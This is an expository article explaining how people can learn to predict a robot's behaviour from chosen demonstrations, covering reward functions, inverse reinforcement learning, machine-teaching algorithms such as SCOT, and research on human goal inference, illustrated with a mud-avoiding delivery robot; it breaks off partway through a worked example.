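# How well people learn to predict a robot from examples of its behaviour

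## What does it mean to understand a robot from examples?

A robot that carries people, works beside them or cleans their floors is easier to live with when they can tell what it will do next. One way to help them predict this is to show them examples of the robot's behaviour, and some researchers in human–robot interaction study which examples to show. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, start with a passenger in a self-driving car that has to change lanes quickly to make a right turn. Another car is already in the next lane, so the passenger's car can either speed up and merge in front or brake and merge behind. It brakes suddenly. A passenger who knows that the car prioritises safety far above efficiency would have expected this, but someone new to the car may be frightened.

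Remembering past rides is of limited help, because the traffic is different every time. Huang and colleagues therefore want people to be able to anticipate the robot in situations where they have never seen it act. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) mentions other people with the same need, such as an engineer who has to certify a delivery robot for all the terrain it might meet, or the owner of a new robot vacuum who wonders how cluttered an area can be before the robot avoids it.

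Both groups try to do this through the robot's reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour. Most robots pick whatever behaviour scores highest, so a person who understands the rule can, in principle, work out what the robot will do in any situation.

### States, features and weights

The standard mathematical description of such a robot's task is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states (for example, where the robot and the obstacles are), a set of actions, a starting state, a transition function, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The transition function gives the next state, or the probability of each possible next state, after the robot takes an action. The discount factor makes a reward count for less the later it comes.

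Each environment, such as a street layout or an arrangement of walls and mud, has its own MDP. Lee and colleagues use the term "domain" for a family of environments with the same actions, discount factor and reward function. An example from one environment can teach a person about another because the two share a reward function.

In most of this work the reward is a weighted sum:

R = w*·φ(s, a, s')

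Here s is the current state, a is the action, s' is the next state, and φ is a list of the features the reward depends on. The list w* holds the robot's true weights, which set how much each feature matters. The dot product multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) used the same form for machines that learn from an expert. In its driving example, a feature might record whether the car has just hit something, or whether it is in the middle lane.

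As Huang and colleagues point out, a weighted sum of features loses no generality, because a feature can be as complicated as needed. But someone who doesn't know what the features are can hardly work out their weights. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the person knows the features, and Lee and colleagues by assuming that the person knows everything about the MDP except w*. Lee and colleagues also told participants in their experiment what the features were, information that a real passenger doesn't get.

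The robot's policy, π, is its rule for what to do in every state, and an optimal policy collects the largest expected total of discounted reward. When the robot follows its policy in one environment it traces a trajectory, ξ, a sequence of states and actions. Adding up the features along the way, each discounted by its time step, gives the trajectory's feature totals:

φ(ξ) = Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

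The reward of the whole trajectory is then w*·φ(ξ), and the optimal trajectory ξ* is the one with the highest reward. A demonstration is an optimal trajectory that the robot shows a person to teach them.

### The delivery robot

Lee and colleagues illustrate all this with a robot that brings a package to a destination across ground with patches of mud. It has three features: mud crossed, battery recharged, action taken. Its weights are in the proportion −3, 3.5 and −1, so each step costs 1, each mud square costs 3, and a recharge earns 3.5. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, kept the robot and its weights. (The delivery robot in their 2021 experiments was a different one, with no charger and other numbers.)

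In their first environment, a patch of mud lies on the direct route, and the robot takes two extra steps to avoid it. In the second, there are two patches, going around takes four extra steps, and the robot drives straight through. For illustration, we assume that the direct route is four steps long and crosses one mud square in both environments, with no discounting (γ = 1).

| Environment | Route | Steps | Mud squares | Reward |
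|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short detour | straight | 4 | 1 | −4 − 3 = −7 |
| Short detour | round the mud | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| Long detour | straight | 4 | 1 | −4 − 3 = −7 |
| Long detour | round the mud | 8 | 0 | −8 |

The charger works the same way, except that it adds points instead of subtracting them. If recharging takes the robot two steps out of its way, it gains 3.5 − 2 = 1.5 points overall, so it stops to recharge. If recharging takes four extra steps, it would lose half a point overall, so it carries on without stopping.

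Someone who has seen only the first demonstration knows that this robot avoids mud and that a mud square is at least as bad for it as two steps, but not how much worse. Lee and colleagues suggest that such a person may well expect a detour in the second environment too. That expected detour is a counterfactual, a trajectory the person thinks the robot might have taken instead. The second demonstration is informative because it contradicts this expectation and shows that a mud square is no worse than four steps.

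### Inverse reinforcement learning with the roles swapped

Reasoning from behaviour back to reward, as in the last paragraph, is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). It looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) set out the problem for observed optimal behaviour and noted that many reward functions can fit the same policy.

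In the usual version, a human demonstrates and a machine infers. Abbeel and Ng wrote that they could drive well but did not believe they could confidently write down a reward function for doing so, with exact weights for following distance, speed, and so on. It seemed easier to show the machine some driving and let it find the weights.

Huang and colleagues swap the roles. The robot already has w*, and the person watches and infers it. There is some reason to think people can do this. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, draw on work in cognitive science in which people treat one another as roughly maximising some reward, and infer what that reward is. In their example, a manager sees a new employee arrive on time every day, concludes that the employee values punctuality, and expects the same at other work events. The manager infers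 a reward from behaviour, then plans forward from that reward to predict behaviour in a new setting. The theory of teaching by demonstration depends on people doing both.

The main difference after the swap is that a robot teaching people can choose its demonstrations, whereas a robot learning from people has to use the ones it gets. The choice matters a good deal. On an empty motorway, a car keeps to its lane at the speed limit however it trades off efficiency against distance from other cars, so a passenger could watch for an hour and learn nothing about that trade-off. The passenger would learn far more from watching the car merge once in front of another.

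When the learner is a person, nobody knows the learner's algorithm. An engineer who builds an inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) system can make it an exact learner, which rules out all and only the sets of weights under which a demonstration would not be optimal. Huang and colleagues expect people to be approximate learners, partly because people cannot always tell an optimal trajectory from one that is very slightly worse. Their driving study tests whether a teacher should allow for this.

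### Machine teaching and the learner model

Machine teaching means choosing the examples that best teach a known target to a given learner. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the benefit of a teacher with a toy problem, in which a learner must locate a threshold between 0 and 1. Items below the threshold are negative and items above it are positive. A learner who receives random labelled items needs on the order of 1,000 of them to locate the threshold to within 0.001. A learner who chooses which items to ask about can halve the remaining interval each time, and needs around 10. A teacher who knows the threshold can teach it to any precision with two items, one negative and one positive, placed close enough together on either side of it.

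One of the delivery robot's two demonstrations gives a lower bound on how heavily the robot penalises mud, and the other gives an upper bound.

Zhu and colleagues also make clear that the teacher must know how the student learns. Suppose the target is a line through the origin with slope 2. For a student who fits lines by ordinary least squares, the single point (1, 2) is enough. A student who uses ridge regression, a variant that pulls every estimate towards zero, would estimate a slope of 1 from the same point if the penalty were set to 1. To teach this student a slope of 2, the teacher has to show a point that isn't on the line, such as (1, 4).

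A robot that demonstrates its own optimal behaviour can't correct for its student in that way. It can't exaggerate. All it can do is choose which environments to be seen in, and in what order. For that it needs a learner model, its assumption about how a person draws conclusions from demonstrations. Lee and colleagues write the task as

choose D to maximise ρ(π̂(D, M), π*), with |D| = n

where D is a set of n demonstrations, M is the learner model, π̂ is the policy that a learner of that kind would reconstruct from D, and ρ measures how similar this policy is to the robot's own optimal policy π*. A wrong M does not stop the calculation. The robot still gets a set of demonstrations out of it, one that is ideal for a student who isn't there.

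### Weights, trade-offs and predictions

"Understanding the robot" can mean at least three things here: recovering w*, having a qualitative sense of the robot's trade-offs, and predicting its behaviour. These are worth distinguishing because a person can achieve one without the others.

Recovering w*, the weights in the robot's reward function, is the most exact form of understanding. Even a perfect learner could recover only their proportions, since doubling all the weights leaves the robot's behaviour unchanged. Knowing the weights is also less useful than it sounds. Lee and colleagues doubt that telling people the reward function would be enough, because getting from a list of numbers to the best route takes planning. That is hard when there are many features, or when a feature is as vague as a driver's aggressiveness. They cite a 2020 study by Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan that suggests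 people understand a policy better when demonstrations accompany the numbers.

A person can also predict the robot without knowing the weights. Someone who believes that a mud square counts as 3.9 steps instead of 3 predicts the robot correctly in both environments in the table, as would anyone whose figure lies between 2 and 4. The error leads to a wrong prediction only in some other environments. For example, if the direct route crosses three mud squares and the way round takes ten extra steps, the robot goes through the mud (9 against 10), but the person expects it to go round (11.7 against 10).

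Abbeel and Ng proved that a machine can perform about as well as an expert without finding out the true reward weights, if it closely matches the expert's expected feature totals. The expected reward of a policy is w*·μ, where w* is the vector of true weights and μ is the policy's expected feature totals. If the learner's totals lie within a distance ε of the expert's, the two policies earn rewards within ε of each other for every set of weights of length at most 1. The main argument for inferring the reward is that this guarantee applies to the task the expert demonstrated and does not carry over to new road layouts, which the passenger has to cope with.

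Huang and colleagues aim to give users a qualitative sense of the robot's trade-offs, which lies between knowing the numbers in its reward function and predicting its behaviour. They argue that users don't need to be able to write down the reward function, or even assign the correct reward to a given behaviour, because an implicit grasp of what drives the robot is enough. This is a premise of their work, not a finding, and how far it holds depends on how finely a person has to distinguish between cases. To support good predictions, a qualitative understanding has to include some rough quantities. Someone who knows only that the robot avoids mud will correctly predict that it takes a short detour, but will wrongly predict that it takes a long one too. Someone who knows that it will go a little out of its way to avoid mud will get both right, provided they take "a little" to mean two steps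 and not four.

Huang and colleagues tested whether participants could predict the car's behaviour. They could not ask participants to write down a set of weights, and people find it hard to drive like somebody else, so they showed participants four possible trajectories in a new environment and asked them to pick the one that best matched the car. A correct pick is evidence that the person can predict the car in that environment, but it does not show whether they did so by inferring a reward.

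### Regret

Predictions can be wrong by a little or by a lot, and regret puts a number on the difference. It is the reward of the robot's optimal trajectory minus that of the trajectory the person predicted, ξ̂, both scored with w*:

regret = w*·φ(ξ*) − w*·φ(ξ̂)

The person who has seen only the first demonstration expects a detour in the long-detour environment. The robot's route scores −7 and the predicted one −8, so the regret is −7 − (−8) = 1. Someone who expects the robot to go round the mud in eight steps when it could do so in six has a regret of −6 − (−8) = 2. If the routes round the left and right are equally short, a person who predicts left when the robot goes right has a regret of zero, which seems right because both routes score the same. Regret is never negative, because no trajectory scores higher than the optimal one.

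The size of a regret depends on the scale of the weights. Lee and colleagues (2024), who scored test answers by regret, scale the weight vector w* to length 1. On that scale the delivery robot's weights are about −0.64, 0.74 and −0.21, and a regret of 1 under the round-number weights used here becomes about 0.21.

Regret also measures errors by the robot's weights rather than by how much they matter to the person. For some gap in the traffic, merging in front and merging behind may score almost the same under the car's weights. A passenger who expects one and gets the other has a regret close to zero, but may be just as frightened as if it were large.

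## What could a perfect learner recover from a finite set of examples?

An exact learner reasons without error and forgets nothing, but it hardly ever arrives at w* itself, because many different weights lead to the same behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that this is true even for a learner with perfect information about the optimal behaviour. The learner can recover a region of possible weights, and a good teacher can make that region small.

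### Scale and the all-zero reward

Demonstrations reveal only the proportions of the weights. For any positive number c,

(cw)·φ(ξ) = c(w·φ(ξ))

so the reward of every trajectory changes by the same factor and their order stays the same. Because of this scale invariance, a delivery robot with weights −3, 3.5 and −1 behaves exactly like one with weights −30, 35 and −10, and no amount of watching will tell them apart.

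No demonstration can rule out a reward whose weights are all zero. Every trajectory scores zero under this reward, so every policy is optimal, as Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) point out in *Value Alignment Verification*.

Lee and colleagues solve both problems in the usual way, by requiring w to have length 1. This leaves one weight vector for each set of proportions and excludes the all-zero reward, whose length is 0. The possible weights form a circle when there are two features and the surface of a sphere when there are three, as with the delivery robot. Lee and colleagues assume that a learner who has seen no examples considers every point on that surface equally likely.

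### What a demonstration rules out

Suppose the robot follows the trajectory ξ* when it could have followed ξ'. If ξ* is optimal, its reward is at least as high, so

w·(φ(ξ*) − φ(ξ')) ≥ 0

The learner can work out the part in brackets by counting features along both routes, which leaves w as the only unknown. The weights that make the left side zero form a plane through the origin (a line, if there are only two features). The inequality rules out the weights on one side of this plane, leaving a half-space.

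There are usually far too many alternative trajectories to list, so the standard method goes through the robot's decisions one action at a time. Let μ(s, a) be the feature totals, discounted and averaged over chance events, that the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The expected reward is w·μ(s, a). If a is the robot's choice in s, no other action b can have a higher expected reward, and therefore

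w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0 for every action b

*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) uses these inequalities to define two sets of weights. The behaviour equivalence class of a policy is the set of all weights under which the policy is optimal. These weights satisfy the inequality in every state, a result that goes back to *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The behaviour equivalence class of a demonstration is usually larger, because its weights need to satisfy the inequality only for the states and actions in that demonstration. Each new demonstration can shrink the set of weights the learner considers possible, but that set always contains the policy's whole class, because every weight in the class is consistent with everything the robot does in that environment.

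(For a single demonstration, checking one changed action at a time can miss something. A trajectory that departs from the robot's policy in two places might beat the demonstration under weights that pass every one-action check. Lee and colleagues note that such trajectories often add only redundant constraints. In their own method they compare whole trajectories from the same starting state, as in the first inequality above, and *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) still defines the class that way.)

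Brown and Niekum give a small example with six squares in two rows of three. The exit is at the top left, the top middle square is grey and the rest are white. A robot that starts at the top right goes down and around the grey square. With a discount factor of 0.9, the class of its policy consists of all weights that give white squares a zero or negative reward and grey squares a penalty at least 2.539 times as large as the white one. Without discounting, the ratio would be 3, because the detour replaces one grey square with three white ones. A single demonstration from the top right is enough to establish both limits on the weights. A demonstration from a less useful starting square shows only that neither colour has a positive reward and that grey is no better than white.

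No demonstration in this grid can put an upper limit on the penalty for grey. The robot never has a reason to cross the grey square, so it acts the same whether the penalty for grey is 3 times the penalty for white or 3,000 times.

### How much does the delivery robot mind mud?

The delivery robot sometimes crosses mud, so both limits are available here. Ignoring the charger for now, let m be the penalty for a mud square, measured in steps. The weights for mud and steps are then −m and −1. The true value of m is 3, but the learner doesn't know that.

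The robot's two demonstrations put m between 2 and 4, and the inequality gives the same limits. In the short-detour environment, the feature totals (mud, steps) are (0, 6) for the robot's route and (1, 4) for the alternative. The difference is (−1, 2), so m − 2 ≥ 0. In the long-detour environment, the totals are (1, 4) for the robot's route and (0, 8) for the detour. The difference is (1, −4), so 4 − m ≥ 0.

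Lee and colleagues measure how informative a demonstration is by how much of the sphere's surface remains after it, since a smaller remainder means that fewer weights could explain what the robot did. With only mud and steps to consider, the sphere is a circle. The first demonstration leaves about 27 of the circle's 360 degrees, if the learner also infers that steps don't earn the robot anything because it never wastes one. The second reduces this to about 12.5 degrees. On its own, the second demonstration would have left much more of the circle, because a robot with no penalty for mud would also have driven straight through.

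Some demonstrations set only very loose limits on what the robot's rewards could be. In the version of the delivery task that Lee and colleagues used in 2021, delivering the package was worth 26 steps. One of their demonstrations takes ten actions, so an exact learner can conclude from it only that a delivery is worth at least 10 steps.

On a grid where the robot moves up, down, left or right, more demonstrations of the same kind can't show where m lies between 2 and 4. If the squares are coloured like a chessboard, each step takes the robot to a square of the other colour, so any two routes between the same two squares differ in length by an even number of steps. A detour can therefore add two steps or four, but not three. When a detour would avoid one mud square, a robot with any m strictly between 2 and 4 takes it if it adds two steps and refuses it if it adds more, so a learner can't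 tell from any number of these choices whether m is 2.1 or 3.9.

Choices that involve several mud squares do help. Suppose the way round is d steps longer than the direct route but crosses k fewer mud squares. The robot then compares km with d. If it goes round, m is at least d/k, and if it drives through, m is at most d/k. For a robot whose true m is 3, this gives the following limits.

| Mud squares at stake | Longest detour it takes | Shortest detour it refuses | What the learner can conclude |
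|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 steps | 4 steps | m is between 2 and 4 |
| 3 | 8 steps | 10 steps | m is between 2.67 and 3.33 |
| 5 | 14 steps | 16 steps | m is between 2.8 and 3.2 |
| 9 | 26 steps | 28 steps | m is between 2.89 and 3.11 |

The range for m keeps narrowing only if the environments grow. Estimating m to within 0.01 would require a stretch of mud 101 squares deep, with one detour that adds 302 steps and another that adds 304.

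Two examples can be enough to recover this one proportion, m, exactly. If one route crosses two mud squares and the other takes six extra steps to avoid them, the routes are equally good for this robot. A learner who sees it take one route on Monday and the other on Tuesday knows that m is at least 3 and at most 3, so it must be 3. If the robot always settled ties the same way, the learner would get only one of these limits.

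### From shrinking a volume to covering constraints

With a handful of environments, a teacher can find the best demonstrations by hand. Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, automated the search. Their algorithm samples many random weights and uses the fraction that satisfy all the inequalities so far to estimate the remaining volume. It then adds whichever demonstration reduces the volume most, and repeats. This greedy method does not always find the best possible set, but if the teacher could evaluate each demonstration exactly, the greedy set would remove at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the volume that the best set of the same size would remove.

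Cakmak and Lopes tried this on four navigation tasks with a machine as the learner. In two of the tasks, the algorithm needed only one demonstration, which started the robot where two very different routes were almost equally good. A learner given demonstrations from random starting points needed about 16 times as many to do as well in those two tasks, and about 8 times as many in the other two.

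They also asked 80 people to choose demonstrations for a machine, and few of them found the best ones unaided. Only 5 of the 40 who received no advice chose an optimal set, compared with 17 of the 40 who were told to look for places where several routes are reasonable. (The paper contradicts itself on the statistics. Its text reports a significant improvement only in the third task, whereas its table shows one only in the second.)

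Brown and Niekum found several problems with using volume. It is hard to estimate when there are many features, and a small remaining volume does not guarantee that the learner will act correctly. Ties also make the algorithm stop too early. If the delivery robot has shown both routes in the tied environment above and nothing else, the learner knows that m is exactly 3 but has no idea what the charger is worth. The possible weights lie on a flat sheet, which has zero volume, so the algorithm stops.

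Their alternative, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), makes a list of the half-spaces that define the policy's class and picks demonstrations until the list is complete. It has five steps:

1. Compute the robot's optimal policy from w*, and the expected feature totals μ(s, a) for every state and action.
2. Write down all the half-spaces that define the class of the policy.
3. Remove the redundant ones. A half-space is redundant if the others already imply it, which a linear program can check.
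4. Generate candidate demonstrations by running the policy from each possible starting state, and work out which half-spaces each one reveals.
5. Pick the candidate that reveals the most half-spaces still missing from the lesson, and repeat until none are missing.

Brown and Niekum's version of SCOT works within one environment, but Lee and colleagues (2021) run the same procedure over a whole domain. Suppose SCOT can choose from the first two rows of the table above. The one-square demonstrations show that m lies between 2 and 4, and the three-square ones show that it lies between 2.67 and 3.33. The second range lies within the first, so SCOT would select only the three-square demonstrations. An exact learner loses no information, though Lee and colleagues expect people to need easier examples first.

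SCOT always terminates, and if the demonstrations contain no errors, the learner ends up with exactly the class of the policy. For a fixed number of demonstrations, SCOT's choices reveal at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the half-spaces that the best set of that size could reveal. Brown and Niekum describe SCOT as a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the smallest possible teaching set, but this factor doesn't apply to the number of demonstrations needed to reveal every half-space. The general guarantee for greedy set cover is weaker there, and it loosens as the number of half-spaces grows.

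Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random 9×9 grids with eight features, where each demonstration was a single action in a single state. An action is wrong here if it is not optimal under the true reward.

| Method | Demonstrations | Reward lost | States with a wrong action | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 s |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 1 s |
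| SCOT without step 3 | 66.7 | 0.001 | 0.6% | 12 s |
| Random choice | 17.7 | 0.015 | 10.1% | negligible |

The volume method took almost three hours and still stopped too early. Choosing examples at random did better on reward than one might expect, but it left the learner wrong in a tenth of the states, which matters if the aim is to predict the robot. All of these learners were programs that satisfy the half-space inequalities almost exactly, so the results measure how good the examples are for an exact learner, not how well a person would do with them.

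A learner could get more out of the same examples by considering why the teacher chose them. Suppose the delivery robot shows the short detour and ends the lesson there. An exact learner concludes that m is at least 2. A learner who trusts the teacher to be thorough might add that the robot probably never crosses mud, because otherwise it would have shown that too. Brown and Niekum built a program that reasons this way, and in a simulated ball-sorting task it learned faster from SCOT's demonstrations than a standard learner did. These extra conclusions depend on how well the teacher chose the examples, and they could be wrong if the lesson ended for another reason, such as a flat battery.

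### What "perfect recovery" can mean

If a learner can't recover w*, the class of the policy seems the natural target. Brown and Niekum support this with a short proposition. A policy planned with any weights in the class loses no reward under w* compared with the robot's own policy, as long as those weights don't give every state the same reward.

The proposition is almost right, but it can fail at the edge of the class. For example, m = 2 is consistent with the short detour, because the two routes tie under these weights. But a learner who settles on m = 2 may well predict the straight route, which scores −7 under the robot's weights, while the detour scores −6. Brown and colleagues point out that, in general, weights on the boundary can make several policies optimal, some of which may be bad. They fix this by replacing "at least as good" with "strictly better" wherever the robot prefers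 one action to another. For the delivery robot, m must then be strictly between 2 and 4.

The other limitation is that a policy's class is specific to one environment. If the map has no charger, no trajectory includes a recharge, and the learner finds out nothing about the charger's weight however long the lesson lasts. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. If a second environment allows differences in feature totals that the first does not, feedback in the second can rule out some wrong weights that even unlimited feedback in the first cannot.

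Their successor to SCOT therefore first looks for the environments that add the most new half-spaces, then chooses what to show in each. They tested it on two kinds of grid world, with 50 layouts of each kind, and kept 10 layouts back for the test. When the algorithm taught by demonstration alone, it used between four and six environments on average. The learner then had zero regret on the unseen layouts of one kind and almost none on the other, while a learner taught by random choices with the same budget made clear errors on both. The learner was again a program, and the unseen layouts came from the same generator as the teaching layouts, so it could still make errors in a new kind of environment.

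Demonstrations are also limited because they only compare the best trajectory with the rest. Larian and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons, a learner who is told how any two trajectories compare, including two bad ones, can narrow the weights further. In the short-detour environment, the robot could report that it prefers driving through the mud (−7) to taking a wasteful eight-step route around it (−8). That puts m below 4 without a second environment. A demonstration could never show this preference, because the robot wouldn't take either route. With only five pieces of feedback, however, demonstrations narrowed the weights most, since each one rules out many alternatives.

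Brown and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that a learner who can design the environments and see the robot's whole policy in each can determine the reward w* to within any error ε. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. For the delivery robot, a similar strategy would halve the range for m with each environment. Seven well-chosen environments would therefore narrow it from a width of 2 to less than 0.02, but someone would have to build them, including the 101-square stretch of mud.

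So perfect recovery makes sense only relative to a set of environments. A learner has achieved it when its weights produce the robot's behaviour in every environment in the set. If the robot only has to decide about single mud squares, a learner that believes m is 2.1 predicts it as well as one that knows the true value. Outside that set, the same belief can lead to wrong predictions. When the robot must choose between crossing ten mud squares and taking a detour of 22 extra steps, the learner wrongly expects it to drive through the mud, which would have a regret of 8.

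## Why do real people learn less than a perfect learner?

Much like the exact learner, a person watching the delivery robot has to think of the routes the robot didn't take, work out which weights would explain its choice, and remember the answer next time. Psychologists have good evidence that people reason about other agents' goals in this way, but much less evidence that they do so precisely enough to recover a set of weights.

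### Reading goals from movement

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed 16 adults short animations of a dot moving through a maze. The instructions described the dot as an intelligent alien heading for one of three goals. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. An alien heading for goal B would have gone through the gap. When an alien walked around the wall instead, participants rated goal A nearly twice as likely as goal B, even though the alien's latest steps fitted both goals equally well. They considered a route the alien had not taken, which is also how the exact learner gets its inequalities.

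Baker and colleagues modelled these judgements with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The last term is how likely the goal seemed before the alien moved. The term before it comes from a simulated planner that usually takes the best available step, and a number β sets how reliably it does so. The most accurate version of the model also let the alien change its goal along the way. Across 99 animations, its predictions correlated at 0.97 with the participants' average ratings. A crude rule, that the goal is whatever the alien last moved towards, reached 0.96, because the model and the rule give similar answers on most animations. The rule failed on cases like the wall with the gap, where it rated A and B about equal.

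Their third experiment is closer to the task of predicting a robot. The 23 participants watched up to four complete paths by the same alien, then judged which of two new paths it would take from a different starting point. One model inferred the alien's destination and any stop it wanted to make on the way, then used these goals to plan from the new starting point. Its predictions correlated at 0.96 with the participants' answers. The correlation was −0.03 for a model that included only final destinations.

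In all these experiments, though, the models assumed that the alien incurred a known penalty for each step, proportional to the step's length. Participants had to infer only where the alien was going. With the delivery robot, everyone can see where the package is going, and people have to infer how large the robot's penalty for crossing mud is.

According to the naive utility calculus, the theory that deals with costs, people expect others to seek rewards and keep costs down (Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2016). Liu and Spelke (2017) describe this as a long-standing principle in work on intuitive psychology, and cite evidence that children reason with it by the age of five. Someone who reasons this way will infer from the robot's detour that mud has a cost for it. Working out that the cost is between two and four steps is much harder, and experiments on goals don't show that people can do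 it.

### Nearly optimal routes

In the short-detour environment, a robot with m = 1.9 would drive straight through the mud, because that scores −5.9 and the detour scores −6. An exact learner who sees the robot take the detour rules out 1.9. To do the same, a person would have to notice a difference of a tenth of a step. This is even harder on a real road because, as Huang and colleagues point out, people can't directly access the exact state of the car and its surroundings.

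The β in Baker and colleagues' model gives a feel for how much this matters. If the robot has only two routes to choose from, a planner with reliability β takes the short detour with probability

P(detour | m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(m − 2)))

The table uses β = 2 and β = 0.5, the values that best fitted participants in the first and second experiments. (Their model applies the noise to each step instead of to whole routes, so the figures are only a rough guide.)

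| Penalty for mud, m | Exact learner who sees the detour | P(detour) if β = 2 | P(detour) if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | rules it out | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| 1.9 | rules it out | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 3 (true value) | keeps it | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| 10 | keeps it | 1.00 | 0.98 |

For a learner who assumes β = 2, the detour is 49 times as likely from a robot with m = 3 as from one that doesn't mind mud. For a learner who assumes β = 0.5, it is only 2.3 times as likely, so this learner can't be confident that the robot minds mud. Both learners also favour m = 10 over the true value if they began with no preference, because a robot that minds mud more is more likely to take the detour.

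The second experiment differed from the first in two ways that might explain the lower β. Its 16 participants had a harder judgement to make, because they saw a long stretch of the alien's path and then rated what its goal had been at an earlier point. The instructions also said that scientists were not sure how the aliens decide where to go. Baker and colleagues suggest that either difference could have led people to assume a noisier agent. If the instructions were responsible, people will learn less from a robot they believe is erratic, however well it chooses its demonstrations.

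### Forgotten examples

A learner needs both of the robot's demonstrations to bound m, because the first gives the lower limit and the second gives the upper. Someone who remembers only the second may think the robot doesn't mind mud at all. If they see the first environment again, they may well predict the straight route, with a regret of 1.

Forgetting changes which examples a teacher should choose. Huang and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which Patil and colleagues taught people better by accounting for the limit on how many examples a learner can recall.

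Baker and colleagues designed their experiments to rely on memory as little as possible. The dot left a trail, and in the third experiment all the earlier paths stayed on the screen. The high correlations therefore come from people who could see the evidence as they reasoned, whereas a passenger has to remember last week's lane changes.

People may also set old evidence aside deliberately. In the model that let the alien change its goal, the latest steps count for more when the chance of a change after each step is higher. The chance that best fitted participants was 0.25 in the first experiment and 0.65 in the second. Setting old evidence aside is sensible if agents do change their minds, but it can also stop people from learning. Suppose someone sees the delivery robot avoid mud on Monday and cross it on Tuesday. An exact learner assumes that the weights were the same on both days and gets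 an upper and a lower limit on the weight of mud relative to steps. The person might conclude that the robot was in a hurry on Tuesday, or that someone had updated its software, and learn nothing about that trade-off.

### What people already believe

The idealised learner in Lee and colleagues' work starts by treating every set of weights as equally likely, but people already have expectations when they first see a delivery robot. One person might assume that mud will clog its wheels, and another that a machine built for outdoor work can handle it. The short detour confirms the first person's assumption and surprises the second person, while the long one does the reverse. Both could learn the right answer, but they need different demonstrations to do so.

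Experimenters often remove these beliefs on purpose. *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations* (Lee, 2024) describes a study that replaced mud and other objects with abstract shapes and colours, so that participants could not guess how the robot would respond to them. This makes it easier to see what people learned from the demonstrations themselves. However, the results reveal little about a robot whose surroundings people recognise, where common sense could help or get in the way.

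Prior beliefs also determine which explanations a person considers. In the third maze experiment, some aliens kept bending their path towards the same empty, unmarked square. Participants expected such an alien to pass through the square from a new starting point too, because they had inferred that it wanted to stop there. This inference was stronger when the detour was longer, or when the alien passed through the square from several starting points. Participants did not infer a stop when a wall explained the bend.

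People may explain a robot's behaviour by features that it doesn't use. Suppose a delivery robot's route round some mud goes past a letterbox. A person might decide that the robot had something to post, especially if the mud doesn't look like much of an obstacle. An exact learner can't make this mistake, because it considers only the features on its list. Huang and colleagues suggest that a related problem may explain their own results, since participants may have inferred an objective from a richer set of features than the car used. Telling people which features the robot uses should help, but they may still consider others.

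### One guess at a time

The exact learner keeps track of every set of weights that remains possible. A person probably has a few in mind, or only one.

Suppose three people have seen the short detour, and each settles on a different value of m that fits what they saw, say 3, 6 and 12. In the long-detour environment, the first person predicts the straight route and the other two predict the detour, all with more confidence than the evidence justifies. Someone who kept all three values in mind would consider the detour twice as likely as the straight route.

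The three separate guesses, averaged over the group, look just like that careful answer. In the maze experiments, Baker and colleagues compared their models with ratings averaged over all participants. The correlation of 0.97 therefore shows that the group's average was close to the Bayesian answer, but not that each person weighed up all the possible goals. A robot teaches individuals, so it can't rely on their errors cancelling out.

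Someone with a single guess may also learn little from a demonstration that should be very informative. The person who settled on m = 12 sees the robot drive through the mud and knows that 12 is wrong, but has no other value ready. To get the full benefit, they would have to work out which values fit both this route and the earlier one. In Lee's first user study, participants found demonstrations less informative the more information those demonstrations held for an exact learner. Lee takes this as a sign that people do not always absorb the information in a demonstration. The thesis also finds that learning more can take more mental effort, as people revise their beliefs.

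The car in Huang and colleagues' driving study (2017) had pairs of opposite strategies, such as merging in front of another car or behind it. When participants had seen only one strategy of a pair, they did worse on the unseen one than when they had seen neither. They tended to think the car would always do what they had seen it do. A person who holds on to one extreme guess would behave like this, but so would a person who copies the example without thinking about rewards.

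### From weights to routes

Someone who has learned the weights still has to turn them into a prediction. Lee and colleagues assume in their teaching objective that a learner with the right weights can plan from them, so the teacher can concentrate on the weights. This is a large assumption for people, because there can be many routes to consider. An open grid has 252 shortest routes between two squares that are five rows and five columns apart, not counting detours.

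In a made-up environment for the delivery robot, a charger lies to one side of a broad patch of mud. There is no discounting, and the robot can recharge only once.

| Route | Steps | Mud squares | Recharges? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the mud | 6 | 3 | no | −6 − 9 = −15 |
| Round the mud | 12 | 0 | no | −12 |
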